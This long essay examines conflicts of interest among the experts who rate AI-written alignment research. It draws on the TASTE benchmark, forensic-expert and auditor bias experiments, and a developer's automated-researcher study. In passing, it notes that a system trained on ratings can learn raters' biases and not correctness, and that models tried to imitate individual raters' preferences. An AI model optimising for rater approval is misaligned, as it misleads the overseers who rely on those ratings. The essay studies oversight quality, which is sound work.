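# Conflicts of interest among the experts who rate AI-produced alignment research

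## How experts rate AI-produced alignment research, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Until recently, people did all of it. AI systems now write research proposals, run experiments and draft arguments in the field, and one leading plan for keeping very capable AI safe is to give AI systems a growing share of this work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines that plan at length.

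Somebody then has to decide whether the work is good. Tests can settle part of this, but much of the rest depends mainly on human experts (called raters below), who read the proposal or paper and score it. Developers, the companies that build AI systems, can use those scores to train the next system. But a rater may have a personal stake in the score, such as a job at the company whose safety is in question, a reputation built on a rival method, or a grant from an interested party. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem, which it calls conflict of interest, since the 1980s, and its definitions apply here with little change.

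### What a test can settle and what it cannot

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify what makes a photograph show a bus, but everyone can recognise one that does. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors of judgement.

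Alignment has more than its share of questions that researchers must settle by judgement. They can make a model more capable by training it, running a benchmark, adjusting the training and repeating, but they can't deploy a powerful model just to find out whether it would do serious harm. Instead, they use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, or readings of a model's internal activity, and judge how well the results predict harm in deployment. Later experiments usually expose bad judgements of this kind elsewhere in science, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, an over-optimistic verdict could put a dangerous system into use before anyone catches the mistake.

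Some alignment work can be tested. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, that researchers can already measure with public benchmarks. An agent proposes a training method and some data, and the benchmark scores show whether they helped. Judgement is needed only to interpret the improvement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cautions in its summary of the work that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

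Researchers disagree about how much of the field is like this. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three sorts of research: "number-go-up" work, judged by whether a metric improved; normal science, judged by whether a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is right; and conceptual research, where people can do little except think about it. He classes much of alignment research as normal science, on which humanity has a decent record, and hopes that automating that part will help with evaluating the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic. They observe that tasks that look clear-cut contain many small judgement calls. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour, for example, has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read the resulting transcript. On either view, only experts can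 rate a good deal of the work, and Carlsmith adds that the field is young and has few experts who can give feedback.

Ratings shape the research-writing system in a few steps. Raters score or compare a batch of outputs. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, because a prediction costs far less than an hour of an expert's time. They then train the research-writing system to produce work with high predicted scores. The system learns what raters approve of, which may differ from what is correct on fuzzy tasks, and it can also learn any consistent bias in the ratings.

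### TASTE: ten raters and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives an unusually full account of experts rating AI-written alignment research. Baig did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and Joren and Benton work at Anthropic. The three wanted to know whether AI models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer, so they first needed to find out what experienced researchers preferred.

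A Claude model wrote the proposals, but they were based indirectly on human ones. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (an AI safety research organisation) and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to research fellows in the programme. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. The team added questions of its own and filtered the list down to 45. The model then wrote 80 short proposals per question, and a series of filters cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. One filter scored each candidate by its resemblance to the closest human proposal, as a stand-in for quality. Baig and colleagues thought this made the proposals better, but acknowledge that it made them less novel.

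The ten raters came from MATS, an independent programme that connects new researchers with mentors, and from Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre. They had between six months and four years of experience in the field, and Baig and colleagues paid them at professional rates. Four raters judged the three proposals for each question. Each rater first worked alone and had 90 minutes for five questions. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for an hour per five questions before both members revised their scores.

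On the scale, 1 stood for a typical idea from a language model, 3 for something a MATS scholar might pitch over lunch, and 5 for the work of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher. Of 1,071 overall scores, only 20 were fives, and 776 were twos or threes. The scale also reflected one institution's standards. Baig and colleagues asked raters to grade as if they were mentors in Anthropic's fellowship, and said one mark of a 5 was that the idea would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. The instructions named Claude, so raters also knew whose model was involved.

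Baig and colleagues measured agreement by inferring from one rater's scores which of two proposals that rater preferred, then checking how often raters from the other discussion pair preferred the same one. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Agreement | Whose preference | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | A rater working alone, any confidence | Raters in the other pair (370 comparisons) |
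| 59% | A rater working alone, strong confidence | The same (76 comparisons) |
| 49% | A rater after discussion, any confidence | The same (353 comparisons) |
| 68% | A rater after discussion, strong confidence | The same (65 comparisons) |
| 77% | After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart (the final benchmark) | A simulated preference, from scores drawn at random from the other pair for each proposal (85 of the 92 benchmark pairs) |
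| 83% | The same benchmark | Only raters who had scored both proposals (50 of the 92 pairs) |

The 53% is barely distinguishable from chance, and discussion alone did not improve it. It rose to 68% only among judgements that raters held with strong confidence after discussion. The 77% comes from easier cases, pairs in which one confident rater had seen a wide gap in quality, so it does not show that raters got better at the task. The simulation was necessary because most of the 92 pairs compared proposals for different questions, and often no single outside rater had scored both. The 77% also depends somewhat on which pairs were included. When Baig and colleagues randomly varied which pairs they dropped from a few over-represented proposals, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time.

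To find out why experienced raters disagreed so much, Baig and colleagues recorded their discussions and used a model to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about empirical questions, such as how well a technique will generalise or how future AI systems will behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one rater had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. The rest involved confusing text, doubts about whether the proposal answered the question, and other reasons. In one exchange, a researcher defended a proposal as the simple first step that somebody ought to take, her partner thought it did little more than carry out the prompt, and they agreed to disagree.

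In another part of the study, Baig and colleagues gave models example ratings to help them predict new ones. The models often tried to identify the techniques that particular researchers preferred. One model justified a prediction by describing a rater who marked down proposals that relied heavily on synthetic data and gave fours rarely, for security measurements on real software. Baig and colleagues regard this as a flawed shortcut, and the examples improved accuracy for only some models. Still, this behavior suggests that a modest number of ratings may reveal enough of a rater's preferences for a model to try to imitate them. Baig and colleagues propose TASTE as a test of trained models and do not propose training on it.

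Baig and colleagues disclose very little about the raters' own ties. They state that they told raters the aim of the study and that they report ratings only under the labels R0 to R9. An appendix reproduces an instruction in which they told models that the raters' backgrounds "span the Anthropic Fellows Program, Astra, ARC, MATS, and CAIS", a list of fellowships and research organisations, but they don't connect any background with an individual rater. They include no conflict-of-interest statement covering the raters and don't say whether any of them had worked with the people who wrote the 93 seed proposals. Links between the institutions do exist. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a fellowship stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly.

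This means an outside reader cannot check whether any score was wrong, though it is not evidence that any was. Checking matters here because one rater's preferences determine 38 of the 92 answers that the benchmark counts as correct, and two raters together determine 65.

### What a conflict of interest is

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. His definition has been influential in medicine, and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on his work in 2009. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the committee refers to circumstances that create a risk of such influence, and this wording is more useful here.

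The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity. In medicine that may be a patient's welfare or the integrity of a trial, and for a rater it is an accurate rating. The secondary interest is anything else the rater stands to gain or lose from the rating. Money is the obvious example, but the committee also lists professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues. Most of these are respectable goals. Conflict rules focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate, and the committee expressly denies that money corrupts more than the other interests do. This matters for alignment research, where many of the stakes are reputational.

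A conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not the person in it gives way to the secondary interest, so saying that a rater has one is not an accusation. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, adds that once the secondary interest has distorted a judgement, the case becomes a different and worse problem, such as negligence or misconduct.

Professionals often object that they would never let such things sway them, and invite others to look at their record. Thompson answers that outsiders can rarely reconstruct a motive, that seriously trying to would be intrusive, and that people are not always aware of their own motives. A better objection is that others should ignore the motive and judge the decision. In medicine this fails because the people affected often cannot judge the decision, and those who can may be able to do so only after the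 harm is done. It fails more badly for fuzzy research, where people turn to raters because they have no independent way to check the verdict.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which in Thompson's scheme depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood rises with the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. A laboratory technician following a fixed procedure has less discretion than the scientist in charge, while someone who rates the overall quality of a research proposal from 1 to 5 has a great deal. The harm depends on what is at stake and how far the consequences spread, and it is more worrying where no independent reviewer can check the decision. Thompson also says that peer review is a better check on the results of particular projects than on the direction and significance of research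 as a whole, and choosing among proposals is largely a decision about direction.

A conflict of interest is easy to confuse with bias, noise, incompetence and honest disagreement. A little notation helps with the first two. Suppose that a proposal has some true quality *q*. A rater's score is then

*s* = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *b* is a steady lean in one direction, which is bias, and *e* is scatter that averages out to zero, which is noise. If *n* raters score independently, the typical size of the noise in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four raters halve it. The leans do not shrink like this. If one rater in four leans by a full point, the average moves by a quarter of a point. If all four share the lean it moves by the whole point, and adding more raters of the same kind will not help. A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect that *b* is not zero. A rater with a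 strong tie may have no lean at all, and a rater with no ties may lean from habit.

Incompetence is a lack of knowledge or care. The TASTE raters who misread a proposal, or had not heard of the earlier work, made mistakes of this sort without necessarily having any stake in the outcome. Honest disagreement occurs when both raters have read the text properly and know the literature, but expect different things of a technique or value different virtues in a project. In that case, there may not be a single *q* for both of them to estimate. When Baig and colleagues averaged confident raters' solo scores with those of their discussion partners, agreement with outside raters did not improve (57%, against 59% before). This fits the idea that much of the spread in scores is more than random noise, but it is weak evidence, because the samples were small and averaging two people's scores removes only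 some of the noise.

### Three ties

Three invented raters show where the secondary interest can come from.

Hanna has an employment tie to a developer. An AI system has written a paper arguing that the developer's monitoring method would catch a misbehaving model, and the developer wants to cite the paper to support a safety claim, a statement that its new model is safe enough to release. If Hanna gives the paper a low score, she makes trouble for a product that pays her salary and for colleagues she knows personally.

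Piotr teaches at a university and has no financial interest in any AI company. He has spent ten years on detecting deception from a model's internal activity, and most of his papers assume that the approach will keep working as models improve. The proposal he is rating would test that assumption. His tie is to a research agenda, meaning the line of work and the assumptions on which he has built his reputation. This tie can lead him to rate the proposal too low. It can also lead him to rate a proposal to extend his method too high, since that work would bring him citations if it went ahead.

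Leila has a funding tie to one foundation, which provides most of the budget of the small non-profit she runs. The foundation has publicly backed a particular approach to AI safety, and Leila is rating an AI-written proposal that criticizes that approach. The foundation will see her rating a few months before it decides on her next grant.

All three might return accurate scores, and they might also be the best people to ask. Piotr probably understands the proposal better than a rater with nothing at stake, because he acquired his expertise and his stake over the same years. Thompson allows for such cases in medicine, where the discoverer and patent holder of a treatment may have to help design the trial for it to be scientifically valid. Such cases are unlikely to be rare in a field with few experts.

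### Why a conflicted score is hard to spot

Suppose Piotr gives the unwelcome proposal a 2 and the other raters give it a 3, the two most common scores on the TASTE scale. If asked why, he can say that he expects the technique to hold up better than the proposal assumes, or that the question is less important than it sounds, and he may well believe it. Differences of these two kinds, in expectations and in weighting, accounted for 44% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues classified. The National Academies committee noticed the same difficulty in medicine, where many decisions are close calls and a professional can give plausible reasons for any of several choices.

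A rater's track record does not reveal much either. The solo preferences of individual TASTE raters matched those of outside raters between 45% and 61% of the time, on between 12 and 53 preference pairs each, and with samples of that size chance alone could produce the spread. Now imagine a conflicted rater who ignores merit altogether, so that his preferences match other people's half the time. If honest raters match each other 53% of the time, an auditor would need roughly 2,200 comparisons for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If honest raters matched 77% of the time, about 20 would be enough. (The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which flatters the auditor.)

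Filtering for confidence and wide score gaps raises agreement, but it is unclear whether this removes conflicted scores. A rater with a stake in a question may feel strongly about it and so give confident scores with wide gaps. In the finished TASTE benchmark, most of the outside votes went against the label on 16 of the 92 pairs. Any of those labels might reflect a conflict of interest, a misreading, or one person seeing something the others missed, and the published data don't show which. A more direct check would compare a rater's scores on work related to their conflicts of interest with their scores on other work, but the auditor would need to know what those conflicts are.

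Agreement is also the wrong measure if the raters share a tie, such as an employer or mentors, because they are likely to share some expectations about which methods work and will therefore agree more often. A panel recruited entirely from one company could exceed 77% agreement while every member had the same bias.

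## Raters employed by the developer whose safety claims are at stake

Hanna works for the developer and has to rate an AI-written paper that supports the developer's monitoring method. Nobody has told her what score to give, but her employment can still affect the verdict in several ways, some of which would operate even if every employee scored honestly.

### How a job can move a score

Salary is a rater's most obvious tie to the developer, but it probably has little influence on any single rating, since few companies would dismiss a researcher over one low score. Equity, meaning shares or options in the company, ties a rater's wealth to the verdict more directly. Suppose a rater named Hanna holds shares worth $500,000, and a delayed release would take 2% off the company's value. A low score that caused the delay would cost her $10,000. If a low score has only a one-in-twenty chance of causing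 the delay, the expected cost is $500. Shares she will receive only if she stays another two years give her a further reason to keep on good terms with her managers.

Promotion and loyalty are harder to quantify. Hanna's manager may remember who held up a release when he next decides whom to promote. Hanna may also like the colleagues who built the monitoring method and not want to embarrass them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes auditors in much the same position, who know their clients personally but not the investors who rely on their reports.

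Release deadlines can bias a group of raters even when no individual rater is biased. A favourable verdict lets the release go ahead, so nobody has much reason to recheck it. An unfavourable verdict delays the release, and a manager may reasonably ask for a second opinion. Suppose each rater is wrong 20% of the time in either direction, and an objection stands only if a second rater independently agrees. Sound papers then fail only 4% of the time, but unsound papers pass 36% of the time, up from 20%.

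The employer also decides who rates, what they rate and which results anybody else sees. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on a legal blog, lists three ways an expert witness's testimony can come to suit the client. The expert may be a hired gun, may unconsciously shade his testimony to be a good member of the team, or may be an outlier whom the client picked for his convenient, unusual views. The outlier needs no incentive. If a developer asked a researcher known for optimism about monitoring to rate Hanna's paper, it would get an honest high score.

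Choosing which results to publish has a similar effect. If a developer collected four honest scores and published only the highest, that score would on average be too high by about one standard deviation of the raters' scores.

Confidentiality terms make selective publication of ratings hard to detect. An employee who gave a paper a 2 may not be allowed to say so when the company publishes a colleague's 4. The terms can also still apply after the employee leaves. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and that people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing the paperwork. A rater who has left a developer may look independent but still hold its shares or be barred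 from criticising it.

### Deliberate shading and unnoticed leaning

Hanna might think the paper deserves a 2 but write down a 3. Or she might sincerely think it deserves a 3, because she gave its weak points the benefit of a doubt that she would not have extended to a competitor's paper. A secret ballot, a penalty or a bonus for accuracy gives a rater who deliberately misreports her score a reason to stop, but it does little for one who believes her score is accurate.

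Moore and colleagues observe that economists, lawyers and journalists usually treat bias as a choice, while psychologists find that it is mostly unintentional. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their version of the psychological account "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often more than they realize.

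### Forensic experts with a pretend client

The closest experiment on experts comes from the courts. Some American states can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if they are dangerous enough, and each side may bring its own psychologist to score the risk. Earlier research, which Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) set out to follow up in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, found that in real cases the state's experts reported much higher scores than the defence's on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard instrument. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that court records cannot explain the gap, because lawyers might hire experts who already favour their side.

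Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed that possibility by assigning the side at random. They offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two risk instruments in return for doing paid scoring work a few weeks later. The 108 who came back each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he acted for the prosecution and the other half that he acted for the defence. Everyone then scored the same real case files, three or four each, for $100 a file. Only four guessed that the consultation was a sham, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, which draws on interviews with the researchers.

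The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the main cases about three points higher on the 0-to-40 checklist than those who thought they were working for the defense. Murrie and colleagues report effect sizes of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert gives the higher score about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference between the sides. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3%. In research settings, two people scoring the same person give scores within two points of each other 92% of the time.

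The bias was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes the effect as much more exaggerated on the more subjective instrument.

Neither experience, specialty nor attitude towards sex offenders predicted which experts favored the side that retained them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie stresses that most people in this work try to be objective and that not every expert showed the effect. Few suspected themselves of bias, though. After the researchers sent participants their scores, public employees thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, while older experts blamed younger ones and newcomers blamed experienced ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations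 Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which forensic evaluators also saw more bias in their peers than in themselves, and trusted willpower and introspection to correct it.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each one, at random, that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had retained them. Their ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly by side, but participants on the defence's side put more weight on the evidence against the statement. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier experiments by Arbiyah and colleagues, in which letters from the supposed client did not create allegiance.

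The German result could mean that the lean affected reasons before it affected scores, or that the sample was too small. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for at least 206 participants but settled for fewer, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Either way, a developer that collects written comments as well as scores would need to check both for a lean.

### Paying people to be accurate

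Murrie's experiment does not show whether the experts believed their scores. Some may have knowingly given the scores their client wanted. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman designed their experiments to distinguish biased belief from deliberate misreporting.

They began with 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, who judged five cases that accounting rules did not settle. Half read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21% of the time (*p* = 0.037). The gap was a little under 0.4 standard deviations, smaller than the largest effect among the forensic experts, and the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. But the manipulation was only a few words of text, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".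 Years of experience made no difference here either.

The other two experiments each used 112 paid volunteers, mostly in their twenties, in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. Everyone read the same material about a company for sale. The agents advised their principals on price, and the principals then negotiated. Each agent also wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents were told to be as impartial as possible and were offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an independent valuation, which eight professors of accounting and finance had set at $14 million. The bonus gave any agent who was only playing a part in public a reason to report their real estimate.

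| Agents' average figures | Working for the buyer | Working for the seller | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, price advice | $11.0m | $18.1m | $7.1m |
| Second experiment, private valuation | $9.8m | $17.6m | $7.8m |
| Third experiment, price advice | $10.7m | $18.1m | $7.4m |
| Third experiment, private valuation | $11.3m | $16.5m | $5.2m |

The advice rows give the midpoint between the highest price agents thought a buyer should consider paying and the lowest they thought a seller should consider accepting. If the agents had been pretending, the private gap should have been close to zero. The private gap was no smaller than the public gap in the second experiment and about 30% smaller in the third. The comparison is rough because the questions were not identical, but most of the bias seems to have been sincere.

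The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated how much. In the second experiment, buyers' agents estimated that it had lowered their private valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, and 25% of them were.

Moore and colleagues also varied the tie between agent and principal. In the second experiment, agents earned a fixed fee, a payment that depended on the sale price, or a small fee with the chance of more business from a satisfied principal. In the third, agents either never met their principal, sat next to them, or spent a few minutes getting to know them. None of these variations significantly changed the bias in the agents' private valuations. Money and friendship may still matter, because 56 agents spread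 over six combinations of side and condition are too few to rule out even a fairly large difference. The average bias was $1.4 million among agents who never met their principals and $3.5 million among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11).

The prospect of future business did change the advice. Only 17% of agents in that condition, compared with about half of the others, endorsed their principal's valuation outright. But two-thirds of the revisions they suggested would have made the principal's position more extreme. A long list of criticisms from an employee therefore doesn't prove that the employee is neutral.

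The design has some weaknesses. The roles were fictitious, a $3 bonus is a weak incentive, and no one risked a lawsuit or a career. The agents had also read their principal's valuation and given public advice before they wrote the private figure, so they may have wanted to appear consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that working professionals have even more reason to appear consistent. A researcher who has defended her employer's method at a conference has that reason when she rates a paper about it.

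### How far the results transfer to research staff

Nobody in these experiments was an alignment researcher, rated research, or judged the work of a permanent employer. Applying the findings to raters employed by an AI developer is therefore an inference, and it is stronger on some points than on others.

Developer-employed raters, like forensic experts, seem likely to show more bias when the task leaves more room for judgment. Forensic experts favored the side that hired them more strongly on the risk instrument that left more to their judgment, and Otzipka and Volbert cite work by McAuliff and Arter in which experts in abuse cases took sides mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. An overall score for a research proposal leaves more room for judgment than either risk instrument, and if raters disagreed as widely as the TASTE raters did, a bias of the same size would be harder to detect.

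It is less clear whether a stronger tie produces more bias. Fifteen minutes with a lawyer and a few hundred dollars were enough to sway experienced experts, but the experiments don't establish that employees, whose jobs last for years, would lean more. Moore and colleagues found no reliable increase in bias when pay was better aligned or acquaintance was closer, and suggest that the bias came from having to answer to somebody with a known preference.

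The forensic experts knew which way their client wanted the score to go, but an employee may have no such side. Hanna's company may have told her that it wants the truth, and if her job is to find holes in its safety methods, professional pride would push her toward a harsher rating. If experts lean because they answer to a partisan, a developer could try to weaken the lean by having raters answer to someone who does not want the release. This is a guess, because no one has tested it on research ratings.

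Bias is harder to offset on a panel of employees than in court, where the judge hears experts from both sides, who lean in opposite directions. Any bias that comes from the employees' shared employer pushes all of them the same way.

### When a developer judges research by its own system

A developer can still have a stake in the verdict after removing most of the raters. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents, working as automated researchers, tried to reduce ten alignment failures and benchmarks scored the results. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, and the third is at the University of California, Berkeley. A later version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

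An employee's leniency cannot change a benchmark score, and many of the benchmarks were public ones built by researchers elsewhere. Chen and colleagues used their discretion beforehand, in choosing the failures, benchmarks and models. They picked failures that were widely studied and plausible in a deployed model, and they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before admitting each benchmark. For each failure, they chose the usable small model with the most room to improve, which makes sense for a study of repairs but also makes large improvements easier to find. Claude models also checked the agents' code, looked for cheating, and acted as both auditor and judge in a further test of behaviour in conversation. If models from one family tend to miss the same kinds of error, all of these checks could miss them.

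The human comparison group shows how much such choices can matter. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to submit 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and none could test an idea and revise it. The agents could do both, and their figure for each failure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, and say they do not regard this as a direct comparison. Anthropic repeats part of this caveat in its summary, which also has a chart for deception showing that the automated researchers close 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers close 20%. The human figure is an average over six ideas. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

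Anthropic's summary is also stronger than the paper on side effects. According to the summary, Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". In an appendix to the blog version, Chen and colleagues report that scores on an instruction-following test fell with all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but the test would usually have missed a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They conclude that the test rules out a collapse but does not show that capabilities were unchanged. The ten drops are stronger evidence together than separately, because if the fixes had no effect, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because several failures share a model and its starting score.

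The retitled version is more cautious in several places.

| | First version | Retitled version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" | "Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures" |
| General capability, in the abstract | "preserving" | "largely preserving" |
| What the human researchers developed, in the abstract | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |
| What decides whether a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment" |

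The main results did not change, and "reliably" still appears in the body. The blog version, under the old title, already used "largely preserving" in its summary. Chen and colleagues give no reason for the new title in the abstract, introduction or discussion. Each edit brings the wording closer to evidence they had already published. Outsiders could have made the same corrections, because the caveats and the appendix were available to read.

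Anthropic says in its summary that the automated method was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but it does not give the size of that procedure, so readers cannot check the figure from the summary. The paper's own comparison, with the published training data of two open models, gives a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, depends more heavily on the developer's judgement. It estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Whether a system led a piece of work or merely helped with it is partly a matter of interpretation, and the models were interpreting work done by their own model family. It is unclear which direction any bias would take, because a high figure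 advertises the product but also strengthens the argument for regulating the company.

### The case for insiders

Recusing every employee would remove these biases, but it would also remove a good deal of knowledge. As an employee, Hanna can run the monitoring method, look at the data behind it and ask the engineer who knows where it fails, while an outsider may have only the paper. The company could give some of this access to outside evaluators working inside it, though they would have their own ties to it.

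The value of access depends on how many raters there are. If raters share a lean *b* and each has independent scatter with standard deviation *σ*, the expected squared error of the average of *n* scores is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Suppose insiders' ratings have a bias of half a point and a standard deviation of 0.6, while outsiders' ratings have no bias but a standard deviation of 1 because outsiders know less. A single insider has a lower mean squared error than a single outsider (0.61 against 1.00), but the average of four outsiders has a lower error than the average of four insiders (0.25 against 0.34). These numbers are invented, and outsiders who lack the same crucial fact will also share a bias. Still, the example suggests using insiders to explain and correct details, and a larger group of outsiders to reach the overall verdict.

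Insiders' expertise is a good reason to listen to them and should reduce misreadings, but the experiments give no sign that it prevents bias. The forensic experts had just trained on the instruments they were using, and experience did not predict how biased they or the auditors were.

Companies also need true answers. One that overrates its own research wastes computing time on bad ideas and may release a model that fails in public. This argument is strong when the company uses the scores only internally, to decide which project to fund next. It is weaker when the score supports a public safety claim, because the company benefits from a favourable verdict immediately, while the harm from a mistake comes later and falls partly on other people. Moore and colleagues note the same imbalance in auditing, where the pressures towards bias are immediate and the penalties are remote. A company's wish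 for the truth also doesn't automatically correct its employees' bias. People in the experiments were still biased when they were paid for accuracy, although a reward much larger than $3 might work better.

Finally, some employees have spoken against their employers' interests to their own detriment. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns. This is good evidence that being paid by a developer does not determine everyone's opinion. It is weaker evidence about the people who stay and rate research, because eight of the thirteen had already left the companies and the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.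 Open dissent also shows that people can refuse to shade their ratings deliberately, but it reveals very little about biases they have not noticed. When sceptics resign, the developer also has fewer of them to choose from as raters.

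## Raters whose own research is supported or undercut

A rater with no ties to any developer can still have a stake in the research itself. Piotr, for example, has a stake in his own method of detecting deception from a model's internal activity. Suppose an AI system writes three proposals in his area. The first would extend his method to a new family of models. The second would detect deception differently, by questioning the model repeatedly and comparing its answers. The third would test whether a model can learn to hide the signals his method uses.

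Piotr has a reason to favour the extension and mark down the other two, since a rival method could replace his and a finding that models can hide the signals would undermine much of his past work. But a project's topic doesn't always show which way his interests would bias his rating, because a rival project might also bring money and attention to the problem he works on.

An auditor could easily miss a rater who both favors extensions of his own work and marks down its rivals. If Piotr adds half a point to each extension, takes half a point off each rival, and sees equal numbers of both, his average score for proposals in his area is the same as it would be without bias. But he scores an extension a full point higher than an equally good rival.

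### Referees and unwelcome results

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) tested how referees react to results that contradict their own approach. Mahoney recruited 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourism, a school of psychology that relies heavily on rewards to change behaviour. Critics had recently argued that rewards can backfire, because children lose interest in an activity once the prizes for it stop. Almost all behaviourists denied this.

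Mahoney made up an experiment on the question, in which preschool children earned toys for solving puzzles. He sent every referee the same introduction and methods, then randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the rest. In the first, the rewarded children stayed interested. In the second, he swapped two labels on the same data, so that reward seemed to have done harm. The third had no results, and the last two had ambiguous results with a discussion favoring one side or the other. He received 67 reviews, which he scored from 0 to 6.

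| Average score | Result favoured behaviourism | Result went against it | No results shown | Mixed results, favourable discussion | Mixed results, unfavourable discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | n/a | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
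| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

All five groups found the topic about equally relevant. But referees rated identical methods 4.2 on average when the result suited behaviourism and 2.4 when it did not. Their average recommendation fell from between minor and major revisions to slightly worse than major revisions.

Referees who saw no results made about the same recommendation (3.4) as those who saw favourable results (3.2). Most of the gap in recommendations therefore seems to come from referees penalising unfavourable results rather than rewarding favourable ones. The methods scores don't follow this pattern, and each of these groups had only 12 to 14 referees, so these details are uncertain.

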